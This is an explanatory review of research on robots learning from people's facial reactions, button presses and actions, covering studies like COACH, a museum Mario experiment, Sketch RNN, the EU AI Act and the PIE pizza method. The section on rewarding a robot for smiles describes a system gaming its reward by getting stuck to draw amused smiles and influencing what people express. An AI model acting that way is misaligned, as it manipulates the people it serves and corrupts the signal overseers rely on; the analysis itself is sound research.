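| 20% of the time | 8 | −2 |
| 90% of the time | 1 | −9 |
| Always | 0 | −10 |

As a robot vacuum improves, its owner gradually stops praising it and shows more disapproval when it makes a mistake. The owner may still value a clean corner as much as before, even if they no longer smile at it.

The dog experiment fits this model only partly. For a dog that always behaves acceptably, another acceptable step has an advantage of zero, but people gave that step −18.3. Perhaps they were punishing the dog for failing to improve. The results are good evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour, but weaker evidence for this formula.

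COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on the model, makes an action more likely after any positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. Without feedback, it changes nothing. TAMER instead treats each signal as an estimate of the action's value, so weak praise can make the praised action less likely. The researchers rewarded a TAMER robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still. When they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward because a single reward was much less than it had predicted.

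One of the researchers did all the robot training, so ordinary users might not get such good results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learning from raw images in the game Minecraft, again with deliberate feedback. If COACH learned from facial expressions instead, it should cope with smiles that become fainter, as long as they still mean approval. But COACH learns how to act without learning a reward function, so the vacuum couldn't use it to work out how much noise a clean corner is worth.

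People may also stop reacting altogether, or leave the room. Arakawa and colleagues prepare for this by giving the robot an ordinary task reward as well. Their program chooses the action with the highest value of

α_q · Q̂(s, a) + α_h · Ĥ(s, a),

where Q̂ is the estimated return from the task and Ĥ is the predicted human feedback. The weight α_h shrinks towards zero as training goes on. In their simulations, the program kept learning well after the feedback stopped. That is fine for a maze, where everyone agrees on the exit. A vacuum whose built-in reward counted only crumbs would gradually become as loud as it was before its owner first frowned.

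## What changes when people are told, or find out, that their reactions count?

Most methods for coping with delay, distraction and fading assume that people keep reacting as they would have anyway. But an owner who discovers that a frown makes the vacuum quieter has a reason to frown more often, or when nothing is wrong. Such a frown may be easier for software to recognise than a spontaneous one, but its meaning depends on what the owner is trying to achieve.

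### Telling trainers to use their faces

The science-museum study by Li and colleagues is probably the most direct comparison between people who thought their faces counted and people who didn't. Visitors came in groups of up to four, usually family or friends, and each trained a separate Mario player. The researchers randomly assigned them to four conditions. In two, they told people to match each key press with a happy or sad face, which would supposedly count as extra reward. In the other two, they mentioned only the keys. One condition of each kind also had a leaderboard ranking the players trained by people in the same room.

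The researchers then trained a neural network to guess whether each key press was positive or negative from two seconds of video around it. They tested it on people who were not in its training data. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| What people heard about | People | Accuracy on positive presses | Accuracy on negative presses | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 62% | 69% | 66% |
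| Keys and faces | 100 | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Keys only, with leaderboard | 135 | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Keys and faces, with leaderboard | 154 | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Telling people to use their faces raised overall accuracy by four points without the leaderboard and five with it. The researchers compared each condition with guessing but not with the other conditions, so part of this gain could be chance, although it appeared both times. The leaderboard made a larger difference, seven or eight points, and didn't require anyone to make faces on purpose. Giving people a stake in the result may therefore do more to make their reactions readable than asking them to be expressive.

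Li and colleagues think that people were exaggerating, and measurements of facial movement fit this explanation. The instruction mainly increased movement around the mouth. With the leaderboard, movement also increased in the upper cheeks and forehead, so almost the whole face moved more.

The clearer signals helped when the researchers tested whether Mario could learn from faces alone. They replaced each key press in the recorded training sessions with the network's guess and retrained Mario. In the first three conditions, Mario did only a little better than with random feedback. In the fourth, it scored around 10, compared with around 20 if every guess had been right. Both scores are low, since finishing a level earns 100 points. The simulation also gave the network the exact moment of every key press, which a robot watching someone at home wouldn't have.

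Li and colleagues expected the instruction to distract people from the keys and so produce worse players. People in both groups pressed the keys about equally often, but the paper doesn't compare how well their players did. We therefore don't know whether people taught less well when they made clearer faces.

Everyone in the study was already judging Mario and pressing buttons. Someone who is only watching might change their expressions much more when told to use their face, because they would not have been teaching before. They might also soon forget the instruction.

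### What deliberate expressions cost

Asking users to make expressive faces avoids much of the ambiguity of spontaneous expressions, but it can require a lot of work from them. For example, the simulated gripper of Veeriah and colleagues kept changing its grip until the user's face showed approval.

That worked well with unfamiliar objects because the software received only the positions of points on the user's face, with no information about the object or the current grip. For the same reason, it couldn't learn that the user preferred a wide grip for a wide box, so the user would have to make an approving face again the next time that box appeared. The user still pressed the button about nine times a round. With only two grips to choose from, the version that relied on buttons alone did better.

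Arakawa and colleagues present their maze car as a step towards robots that learn from natural reactions, such as a communication robot that infers feedback from its user's facial expressions. But anyone who knows the car's fixed rule (a happy face is good, an angry or sad one bad) can deliberately make faces to signal "good" or "bad". The researchers demonstrated the car with a real person, but their measured comparisons between learning methods used simulated observers. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about how well the method would work with people who don't know the rule.

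Making faces can also be tiring. Li and colleagues gave their trainers no practice session, partly because they worried that people would get tired of expressing emotions. Their sessions lasted at most 15 minutes, so fatigue could be a bigger problem with a robot vacuum, which might run every day for years.

People who know their reactions count may also replace a spontaneous expression with a performed one. Someone who finds it funny when Mario falls into a pit has to suppress the laugh and look sad. This helps a robot that is learning to play Mario, because the sad face shows the trainer's judgement and the laugh would have been misleading. But the laugh would be better evidence for a robot that is learning what the person enjoys.

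Training a reaction mapping on performed faces and then using it on spontaneous ones is also risky. In the web-form study, classifiers did far worse on natural expressions than on acted ones. The museum recordings would allow a similar test, training a network only on people who were told to use their faces and testing it on people who weren't.

Asking people to give feedback with their faces seems worthwhile for a short calibration session, especially if the robot would otherwise mistake approval for disapproval or the reverse. In everyday use, it removes the main advantage of unprompted reactions, which is that they take no effort, and a button might then be easier for everyone.

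### When an observer becomes a teacher

People can also work out for themselves that their reactions count. Suppose a robot vacuum moves to another room whenever its owner frowns. After a few times, the owner may notice the connection and try frowning on purpose. If the vacuum leaves again, the owner has learned to control it, and the frowns have become explicit feedback even though no one told the owner to give any.

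Deliberate frowning can help the robot if its software accounts for the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner used to frown during 30% of the noisy passes they minded and 10% of those they didn't. Starting from a probability of 0.5 that the owner minded a pass, a frown raised it to 0.75, and the absence of a frown lowered it only to 0.44. Once the owner frowns on purpose, the rates might be 90% and 5%. A frown then raises the probability to 0.95, and its absence lowers it to 0.10. Software that still used the old rates would learn too little from frowns and almost nothing from their absence.

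The owner may also exaggerate their frowns to get their way. Suppose two people share a flat, and one values a clean floor at +3 while the other values the noise at −2. A vacuum that adds these up should clean. If the second person exaggerates until the software estimates −6, the vacuum stops, although cleaning would leave the two better off overall. The first person could respond by exaggerating their smiles, and then neither person's face would be a good guide to how much they care.

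Cui and colleagues warn about "adversarial reactions". In their example, a robot tries to move through busy hospital walkways without causing disruption, and someone who knows that it adapts to facial reactions could manipulate it at other people's expense. They did not test whether this happens.

Cui and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about whether observers start to teach. In the main Robotaxi sessions, people's faces had no effect on the bus, so there was no connection to discover. In the live test, the bus responded to the ten friends' faces, but the paper doesn't report whether any of them noticed this or tried to steer it. The museum study shows that people move their faces more when they think it will help, but the researchers had also asked them to.

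A better experiment would show half the participants a bus that responds to their faces and the other half recordings of the same drives. If only the first group's expressions became larger or better timed, it would probably be because they had begun to teach the bus. Asking them afterwards what they thought controlled the bus would help check this.

### Rewarding a robot for smiles

A robot can also learn to influence people's faces. If it is rewarded for the number of smiles it receives, a smile of satisfaction counts the same as a smile of amusement at its mistakes. If an owner smiles one time in five when a robot vacuum cleans well and four times in five when it gets stuck under the sofa, a vacuum that maximised smiles would get stuck as often as possible.

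The problem is less severe if the robot treats smiles as evidence about the reward function instead of as the reward itself. The two approaches choose different actions:

- A robot rewarded for smiles chooses the action a with the highest P(smile | a).
- A robot that treats smiles as evidence chooses the action with the highest expected R(a), given the reactions so far.

If people laugh at a stuck vacuum equally often whether they mind or not, the second robot should learn nothing from the laugh. But to get this right, it needs an accurate model of when people laugh. If the model is wrong about one action, a robot that chooses the action with the highest estimated reward may choose that one.

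Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, tested a system optimized directly for positive facial expressions. They used Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple pictures of things such as cats and crabs. In a pilot with seven people and 30 sketches, highly rated sketches tended to get more smiles (correlations of 0.55 for amusement and 0.58 for contentment) and less frowning. The researchers then recorded 28 people's faces as they looked at 334 sketches.

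Sketch RNN makes each drawing from a list of 128 numbers. The researchers trained one network to predict people's facial reactions from these numbers, and another to change the numbers so that the predicted reaction became more positive. With the changed numbers, Sketch RNN drew cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers.

Some of the smiles had little to do with the quality of the drawings. People smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings, or at their own faces in the webcam picture, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. The app's web address included the words "facial feedback for AI", so people had reason to suspect that their faces mattered. Their expressions also showed more sadness and less concentration as they saw more sketches.

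Even so, pursuing smiles in this case led to drawings that people liked better. In a blind test, 79 people preferred the new network's sketches 2,843 times (62%) and the original's 1,770 times. In a separate test with 76 people, the new sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness, but did not significantly change contentment or concentration.

This might not hold elsewhere. Making people smile is much of what they want from a drawing, but not from a vacuum cleaner. The second network could also limit how much it changed each drawing, and the researchers trained it on only one round of recorded reactions. If it had kept learning from reactions to its own drawings, it would have had many more chances to find pictures that made people smile for the wrong reasons. The preference test would still have caught this, which is a good reason to check any such system against what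 people say they prefer.

Jaques and colleagues argue that an AI motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against their interests. That holds only as long as the satisfaction people express reflects their interests, and a system that can influence what people express may make it reflect them less.

Other systems have used expressions as rewards for different purposes. Cui and colleagues describe a 2019 system by Zadok and colleagues that predicted when people demonstrating a task would smile, then steered a program towards situations where smiles were likely. This improved the program's exploration, so the smiles helped guide what it tried even if they didn't define its goal. Li and colleagues describe robots that adjusted their humour to an audience's laughs and smiles, and in that case getting a smile is close to being the goal.

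They also describe a tutoring robot by Gordon and colleagues that spent two months in preschool classrooms with 34 children. Its reward combined how positive the children's expressions were with how engaged they seemed. The robot learned to personalise how it motivated each child. But a child may smile more at an easy exercise than at one that teaches something, so a tutor also needs to measure learning.

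### Consent changes the reaction

Robot owners can't give informed consent to the use of their reactions unless they know their reactions will be used. Unprompted reactions are most spontaneous when people don't know this, so getting consent tends to make them less spontaneous. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by explaining the details only afterwards. That can work for a single session, but a company selling a robot vacuum could hardly wait a year to tell owners what its camera is for.

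The robot will also see visitors who have not agreed to anything. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could use their method without consent to infer people's beliefs about sensitive topics, make messages more persuasive or influence behaviour. They add that a reaction mapping may work worse for groups poorly represented in its training data, and that nobody should treat its output as a description of a person's character.

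### Is a preference an emotion under the EU AI Act?

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans selling, putting into service or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education (official wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*). The ban applies even when people consent, with exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. A recital in the Act's explanatory text justifies the ban by citing the imbalance of power in work and education and the intrusiveness of such systems (reproduced by DATUREX).

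The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions. The ban doesn't cover a robot vacuum at home, but Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) explains that emotion AI outside the prohibited category counts as high-risk. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists later dates for the high-risk rules among the European Union's July 2026 amendments to the Act.

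If the same vacuum cleaned an office and learned from employees' faces, its maker might argue that it inferred preferences, not emotions, but this argument looks weak for most systems that learn from faces. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, and DATUREX's *Recital 18* lists satisfaction and amusement as examples. A reaction mapping estimates how good or bad an event was for someone, which is very close to estimating their satisfaction. Veeriah and colleagues describe their method as learning "a mapping from facial expression to user satisfaction".

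The same recital excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, such as a frown or a smile, unless the system uses them to infer emotions. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports the European Commission's example that identifying a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. A vacuum that learns from frowns to run more quietly goes beyond detection, because it infers how the person experienced the noise.

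Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers inferring a preference that looks more like an intention, such as wanting the vacuum to leave. The definition mentions intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that the ban is narrower than the definition. The law firms Freshfields and Stevens & Bolton read the Commission's guidelines as extending the ban to intentions. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

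Either of two design changes might keep the office vacuum outside the ban. It could learn from actions, such as employees switching it off, since Stevens & Bolton note that the ban doesn't cover inferences from non-biometric data. Or the employees could agree on a signal, such as raised eyebrows for "stop". The software would then only need to detect the raised eyebrows and stop the vacuum, without estimating how anyone felt. That is probably easier to defend, but it requires telling everyone exactly how to react.

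## Does it help to combine reactions with people's actions and direct answers?

Besides reading spontaneous expressions or relying on agreed signals, a robot can ask a question or watch what the person does next, then use the answer or action to interpret the person's expression.

In the earlier example, even a thousand smiles left a robot vacuum's software with a probability of only 0.6 that its owner liked the way it cleaned under the sofa, because the owner's smiles might be reversed. Now suppose the vacuum asks once, the owner says yes, and such answers are right nine times in ten. The probability becomes

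0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93.

If the owner says no, it falls to 0.14. Either way, the software also learns what this owner's smiles probably mean, so it can use them to judge behaviour it has never asked about.

One answer helps this much because its errors and the smiles' errors have different causes. But someone who smiles at the vacuum to be polite may also say yes to be polite. The answer and the smile will then both be wrong for the same reason, and combining them will mainly make the software more confident rather than more accurate.

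### When is a question worth asking?

Questions interrupt people, so the robot needs to choose them carefully. Suppose repeating a behaviour is worth 1 if the owner likes it and −1 if not, and stopping is worth 0. If p is the probability that the owner likes it, then without asking, the robot can expect at most the larger of 0 and 2p − 1. If the robot asks and the owner always answers correctly, it can expect p, because it repeats the behaviour only after a yes. The question is therefore worth the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 0.4 at p = 0.6 but only 0.05 at p = 0.95.

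If an interruption lowers the owner's utility by 0.2, the robot should ask only when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. A reaction can then be useful even if its meaning is unclear. For example, if an odd look lowers p from 0.95 to 0.7, the robot should ask, even though the look isn't enough reason to stop.

*Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* (Candon, 2023) proposes timing questions in roughly this way. A robot that suspects a negative reaction could ask whether its last action was unwanted, what it should have done instead, or why the action was wrong. It could also ask for help if the person's face hasn't changed after several actions. *Leveraging Implicit Human Feedback to Better Learn from Explicit Human Feedback* (Candon, 2024) suggests predicting how people usually respond to an action and asking when someone's response is very different. For example, a robot might ask if it brings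 an ingredient and expects a smile, but the person keeps glancing at the recipe.

In that example, the person may be glancing at the recipe because the robot brought the wrong thing, or because they are trying to read it. If they are reading, it is a bad time to ask a question, and Candon acknowledges that distracted people give poor feedback. The software would need to judge whether the person is free to answer as well as whether their reaction is unusual.

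The same proposal also has the robot use reactions to judge how strongly someone means a button press. If a person presses "bad" and rolls their eyes, the robot should give that press more weight than one made after some hesitation.

Candon doesn't seem to have tested either part yet. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (2025) lists both as plans for the following 12 to 18 months, and neither is among the experiments in Candon's 2026 dissertation. The closest test is probably Stiber and colleagues' robot arm, which asked questions when it detected a possible reaction. But that arm was designed to detect its own mistakes, not people's preferences. The researchers also compared it with an arm that never asked, so we don't know whether reactions were a better guide to when to ask than a timer would have been.

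### Reminding people to give feedback

A robot can also remind people to give feedback and let them choose when to give it. Candon's dissertation describes a 2023 experiment on such reminders during the Space Invaders games recorded in REACT-Nao. Players pressed the up arrow for "good job" and the down arrow for "bad job". They knew that the robot would not change its play during the session, but that the researchers would use their feedback to improve it later.

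In games 3 and 4, the robot reminded half the players to give feedback just before it first crossed to their side of the screen, and reminded the other half after it returned. It also said "I" to half the players and "we" to the others, so the reminder was about making either the robot a better player or the two of them a better team. The analysis covers 71 players.

The timing of the reminder made a large but brief difference. In the ten seconds after it, players who were reminded before the crossing gave feedback at a rate of 22 presses a minute, compared with 12 for those reminded afterward. The early group also responded sooner, after an average of 3.2 seconds instead of 6.4. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the early group saw the robot do something new after the reminder. But the researchers also compared the two groups over the same ten seconds of play, when only one had heard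 a reminder. That group again gave about 22 presses a minute, while the other gave 7.

Over whole games, neither timing nor framing significantly changed the amount of feedback. The reminder also had a weaker effect the second time. People pressed about 20 times a minute after it in game 3 and 14 times a minute in game 4. A robot vacuum that gave a reminder every evening might soon get little extra feedback from it.

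Saying "we" made players feel better about the process. They agreed more strongly that their feedback was helpful (5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for "I") and found the robot less annoying (1.8 compared with 2.4). They also rated it as better at the game, although it played the same way.

One reason for caution is that the two timing groups already gave feedback at different rates in the first two games, before the robot reminded anyone. The researchers corrected for this with four measures, including how much feedback each player had given in the tutorial. They chose the measures after noticing the difference, so the correction may be incomplete.

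The experiment measured how much feedback people gave, not how accurate it was. When players chose their reasons from a list, 30% included "randomly". About 84% of presses were positive, which may mean that people liked the robot's play or were reluctant to criticise it. A well-timed reminder would have given the robot more feedback, but we can't tell how much more it would have learned.

### Learning from what people do

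In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot learns people's preferences from both their button presses and their actions while making a pizza. The actions reveal some preferences even when people don't press a button. The method, PIE (Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback), does not use faces.

The robot fetches ingredients and the person assembles the pizza. Both know the recipe, but the robot doesn't know how the person likes to work. For example, some people may want the cheese on before the sauce, and others may want only one ingredient on the table at a time.

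PIE gives the person and the robot one reward function each:

R_H(s, a) = G_H(s, a) + γ · w·φ_H(s, a)

R_R(s, a) = G_R(s, a) + γ · w·φ_R(s, a)

The subscript H stands for the human and R for the robot. G is the reward for progress on the recipe. The features φ describe an action, such as whether it puts one ingredient before another, and the weights w measure how much the person cares about each feature. There are eight weights, six for the order of ingredients and two for how many are on the table. γ sets how much preferences count relative to the recipe, and does not discount later rewards.

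The same w appears in both lines. If a person's actions show that they want pepperoni before cheese, the robot can infer that it should fetch the pepperoni first.

The software records each piece of feedback as a set of accepted actions and a set of rejected ones:

| What the person does | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Takes an action | That action | Everything else the person could have done |
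| Presses "good" | The robot's action | Everything else the robot could have done |
| Presses "bad" | Everything else the robot could have done | The robot's action |

It then applies the Boltzmann-rational model to these sets. The probability of a piece of feedback, given the weights, is

P(accepted | w) = Σ exp(β · R(a)) over the accepted actions / Σ exp(β · R(a)) over both sets,

where R is the person's reward function for task actions and the robot's for button presses. The two kinds of feedback also have separate values of β, because someone may be careful with the buttons and careless with the toppings, or the other way round. The software multiplies the probabilities of all the feedback so far and looks for the weights that make the product largest. If the person doesn't press a button, only their task action goes into the product for that step, so PIE doesn't treat the missing press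 as approval.

### One step of a pizza by hand

Suppose the sauce is on the pizza and the robot brings cheese, while pepperoni and mushrooms are still in storage. The person returns the cheese and presses "bad". To keep the sums short, consider a single weight w for having pepperoni before cheese, and only two possible values, 1 for someone who wants the pepperoni first and −1 for someone who wants the cheese first. Let γ be 2 and both values of β be 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

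The person could have added the cheese or returned it. Adding it earns 1 for progress but puts cheese before pepperoni, so it is worth 1 − 2w. Returning it is worth 0. For someone who wants pepperoni first, adding the cheese is worth −1, so they return it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. For someone who wants cheese first, adding it is worth 3, so they return it with probability 1 / (1 + e³) = 0.047.

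The robot could have fetched cheese, pepperoni or mushrooms. Each earns 1 for progress, and the preference adds −2w for cheese, 2w for pepperoni and nothing for mushrooms. If the person wants pepperoni first, the three are worth −1, 3 and 1. The accepted set after "bad" contains pepperoni and mushrooms, so the probability of the press is

(e³ + e¹) / (e⁻¹ + e³ + e¹) = 0.98.

If the person wants cheese first, the same calculation gives 0.13.

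With equal probabilities beforehand, the press alone would raise the probability of "pepperoni first" to 0.88 and the returned cheese alone would raise it to 0.94. Together they raise it to 0.99. (PIE looks for the best-fitting weights instead of calculating these probabilities, but the same numbers determine the fit.)

If something else was already on the table, both signals would also fit a person who wants only one ingredient there at a time. PIE has weights for that too, but it needs further steps to separate the two preferences, such as one in which cheese arrives at an empty table.

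The conclusion depends heavily on β. With β at 0.1 for task actions, the returned cheese alone would raise the probability of "pepperoni first" to only 0.55. With β at 10, the probability would rise above 0.9999, so if the person returned the cheese by accident, the software would assign almost all the probability to a preference they may not have.

β also determines which signal wins when the two conflict. Suppose the person presses "good" when the cheese arrives, perhaps because the robot was quick, and then returns it. With both values of β at 1, the probability of "pepperoni first" is 0.22, so the button outweighs the action. If β for buttons is only 0.5, the probability is 0.68 and the action outweighs the button. One way to build Candon's idea about hesitant presses would be to give each press its own β and lower it when the person hesitates. PIE uses one value for all of a person's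 presses.

### What happened in simulation

Candon and colleagues first tested PIE on 100 simulated people, who each made ten pizzas. They measured the distance between the true and estimated weights, where 0 is a perfect estimate. The final error was 0.25 with buttons only, 0.24 with task actions only, and 0.15 with both.

These figures are averages over β values of 0.1, 1 and 10. The simulated people chose their task actions according to each value, but their button presses were always correct. With β at 0.1, the software therefore treated perfect button presses as nearly random, and the error with buttons only was 0.44. Judging by the averages, that error was about 0.15 or 0.16 at the other two values, where combining the feedback gave 0.08 and 0.09. Combining still clearly helps, but a little less than the overall averages suggest.

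The combined version also had more feedback to learn from, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of feedback rather than from having two sources with different errors. Running the buttons-only version on twice as many pizzas would help separate these explanations.

In a second simulation, the researchers deliberately gave the software a wrong β. The final error was significantly higher when the β for how reliably people chose their task actions was wrong. This mattered most when the simulated people were fairly unreliable (β = 1) but the software was set to treat them as very reliable (β = 10), much as in the example of the accidentally returned cheese. A wrong β for the buttons did less harm, with an average error of 0.12 compared with 0.10. The error was highest when both β values were wrong, and using the better β for the buttons did not make up for a wrong β for the actions.

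The simulated people were ideal subjects for PIE because they followed the same formula that the software used to interpret them and pressed a button at every step. The simulation is good evidence that the method works if its assumptions hold, but we can't learn from it whether real people satisfy them.

### What happened with 21 people

The researchers then invited 21 people, 16 of them students, to make pizzas with a real robot arm. The robot photographer Shutter was also at the table to talk and occasionally remind them to give feedback. Each participant chose a preference from a set, and the experimenter went through hypothetical situations to check that they understood it. Each person made a practice pizza and then three more. The software calibrated to each person by using the practice pizza to estimate both values of β.

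During the session, the arm followed the recipe regardless of the person's preferences. The researchers ran the learning software on the recordings afterwards. To test the estimated weights, they simulated a robot that used them and counted how many of its actions differed from the best ones for that person.

| Feedback | Final error in the weights | Share of wrong robot actions |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 47% |
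| Task actions only | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

The error in the weights was lowest with both kinds of feedback, as in the simulation, but the overall difference between the three conditions was not significant (p = 0.07). The error with buttons only was significantly higher than the average of the three conditions (p = 0.037). The researchers did not directly compare pairs of conditions, and they advise caution.

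Using task actions alone led to a slightly smaller share of wrong actions than using both task actions and button presses. The gap is three percentage points and the standard errors are about six or seven, so the difference could easily be chance. Still, wrong actions are what a person at the table would notice, and on that measure there is no sign that the button presses added anything. The study offers some evidence that task actions are more informative than button presses, but very little that combining the two beats task actions alone.

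All the errors in the weights were also much larger than in the simulation, probably partly because people made three pizzas instead of ten. Real people may also press buttons for reasons the model leaves out, as the players who pressed them "randomly" did. The estimates of β may have been poor too, because they were based on only one practice pizza, and the simulation had shown that a wrong β makes the results worse.

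A robot that used PIE during the session might get different results. Once it started bringing the pepperoni first, people would have fewer reasons to return the cheese or press "bad", so the robot would have less to learn from as it made fewer mistakes.

### Do people want from the robot what they do themselves?

PIE can learn from task actions only because it assumes that the same weights determine both what people do and what they want the robot to do. The assumption is reasonable for the order of toppings, since there is only one pizza. It is less safe for other preferences. Someone may leave jars all over the table while they cook and still want the robot to keep its own side clear. A person who vacuums noisily on Saturday mornings may want a robot vacuum to be quiet, because the noise bothers them only when they are doing something else.

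The experiments can't show how often the assumption fails. In the simulation, the researchers used the same weights for both roles. In the study, participants chose preferences about the collaboration as a whole, and the experimenter made sure they understood these preferences. Researchers could test the assumption better by asking people separately how they like to work and how they would like the robot to work, then checking how often the answers agree.

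If a person's actions and button presses often conflict, the software could estimate a separate set of weights for each and assume only that the two sets are probably similar. The robot could then still use the person's actions to make a first guess about what to do, and button presses could correct it. A single set would have to be a compromise between the two, which may be wrong for both.

The method also assumes that people choose each action for its immediate reward, so it could misjudge someone who adds the mushrooms early to make room for the olives. Another assumption is that the features that might matter are known in advance. If a person returns the cheese because the container is dirty, PIE has no weight for that and may attribute the action to a preference about order. Candon and colleagues suggest that future versions could look further ahead and learn which features people care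 about.

### What would faces add?

Adding facial expressions to PIE would be harder than adding another button, because PIE treats every signal as a choice and people may not choose to frown. A reaction mapping could avoid this problem by estimating directly how likely a frown is under each set of weights, and the software could multiply that probability by the others. To be useful, the mapping would need to account for how this person frowns and whether the frown was about the cheese.

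The Space Invaders study that added facial reactions to survey answers found small improvements that might be due to chance. The robot arm of Stiber and colleagues is a 2025 example of facial reactions working alongside direct answers. When a reaction is ambiguous, it makes sense to use it only to prompt a question, because a system that misreads a smile will then ask an unnecessary question instead of learning something wrong.

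Researchers can look for similar benefits in existing recordings. The two REACT datasets contain people's faces together with their button presses or ratings, which the EMPATHIC recordings lack. In the Space Invaders sessions, for example, software could try to predict from a player's face whether they are about to press "good" or "bad". Candon suggests that this would reduce how often people need to press anything. Most of the presses were positive, though, so there are far fewer examples of what people look like before a negative one.

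It remains unclear what a robot should do when a facial expression conflicts with a button press, especially in a group. In an example from Candon's dissertation, a robot hands Alice a topping and she smiles. Bob then presses the "bad job" button, and Alice looks sad. She may be sad about the topping or about Bob's feedback. Multiplying the probabilities as PIE does would treat Alice and Bob as one person with mixed feelings, so the software would need separate weights for each of them before it could learn anything from Alice's second expression.
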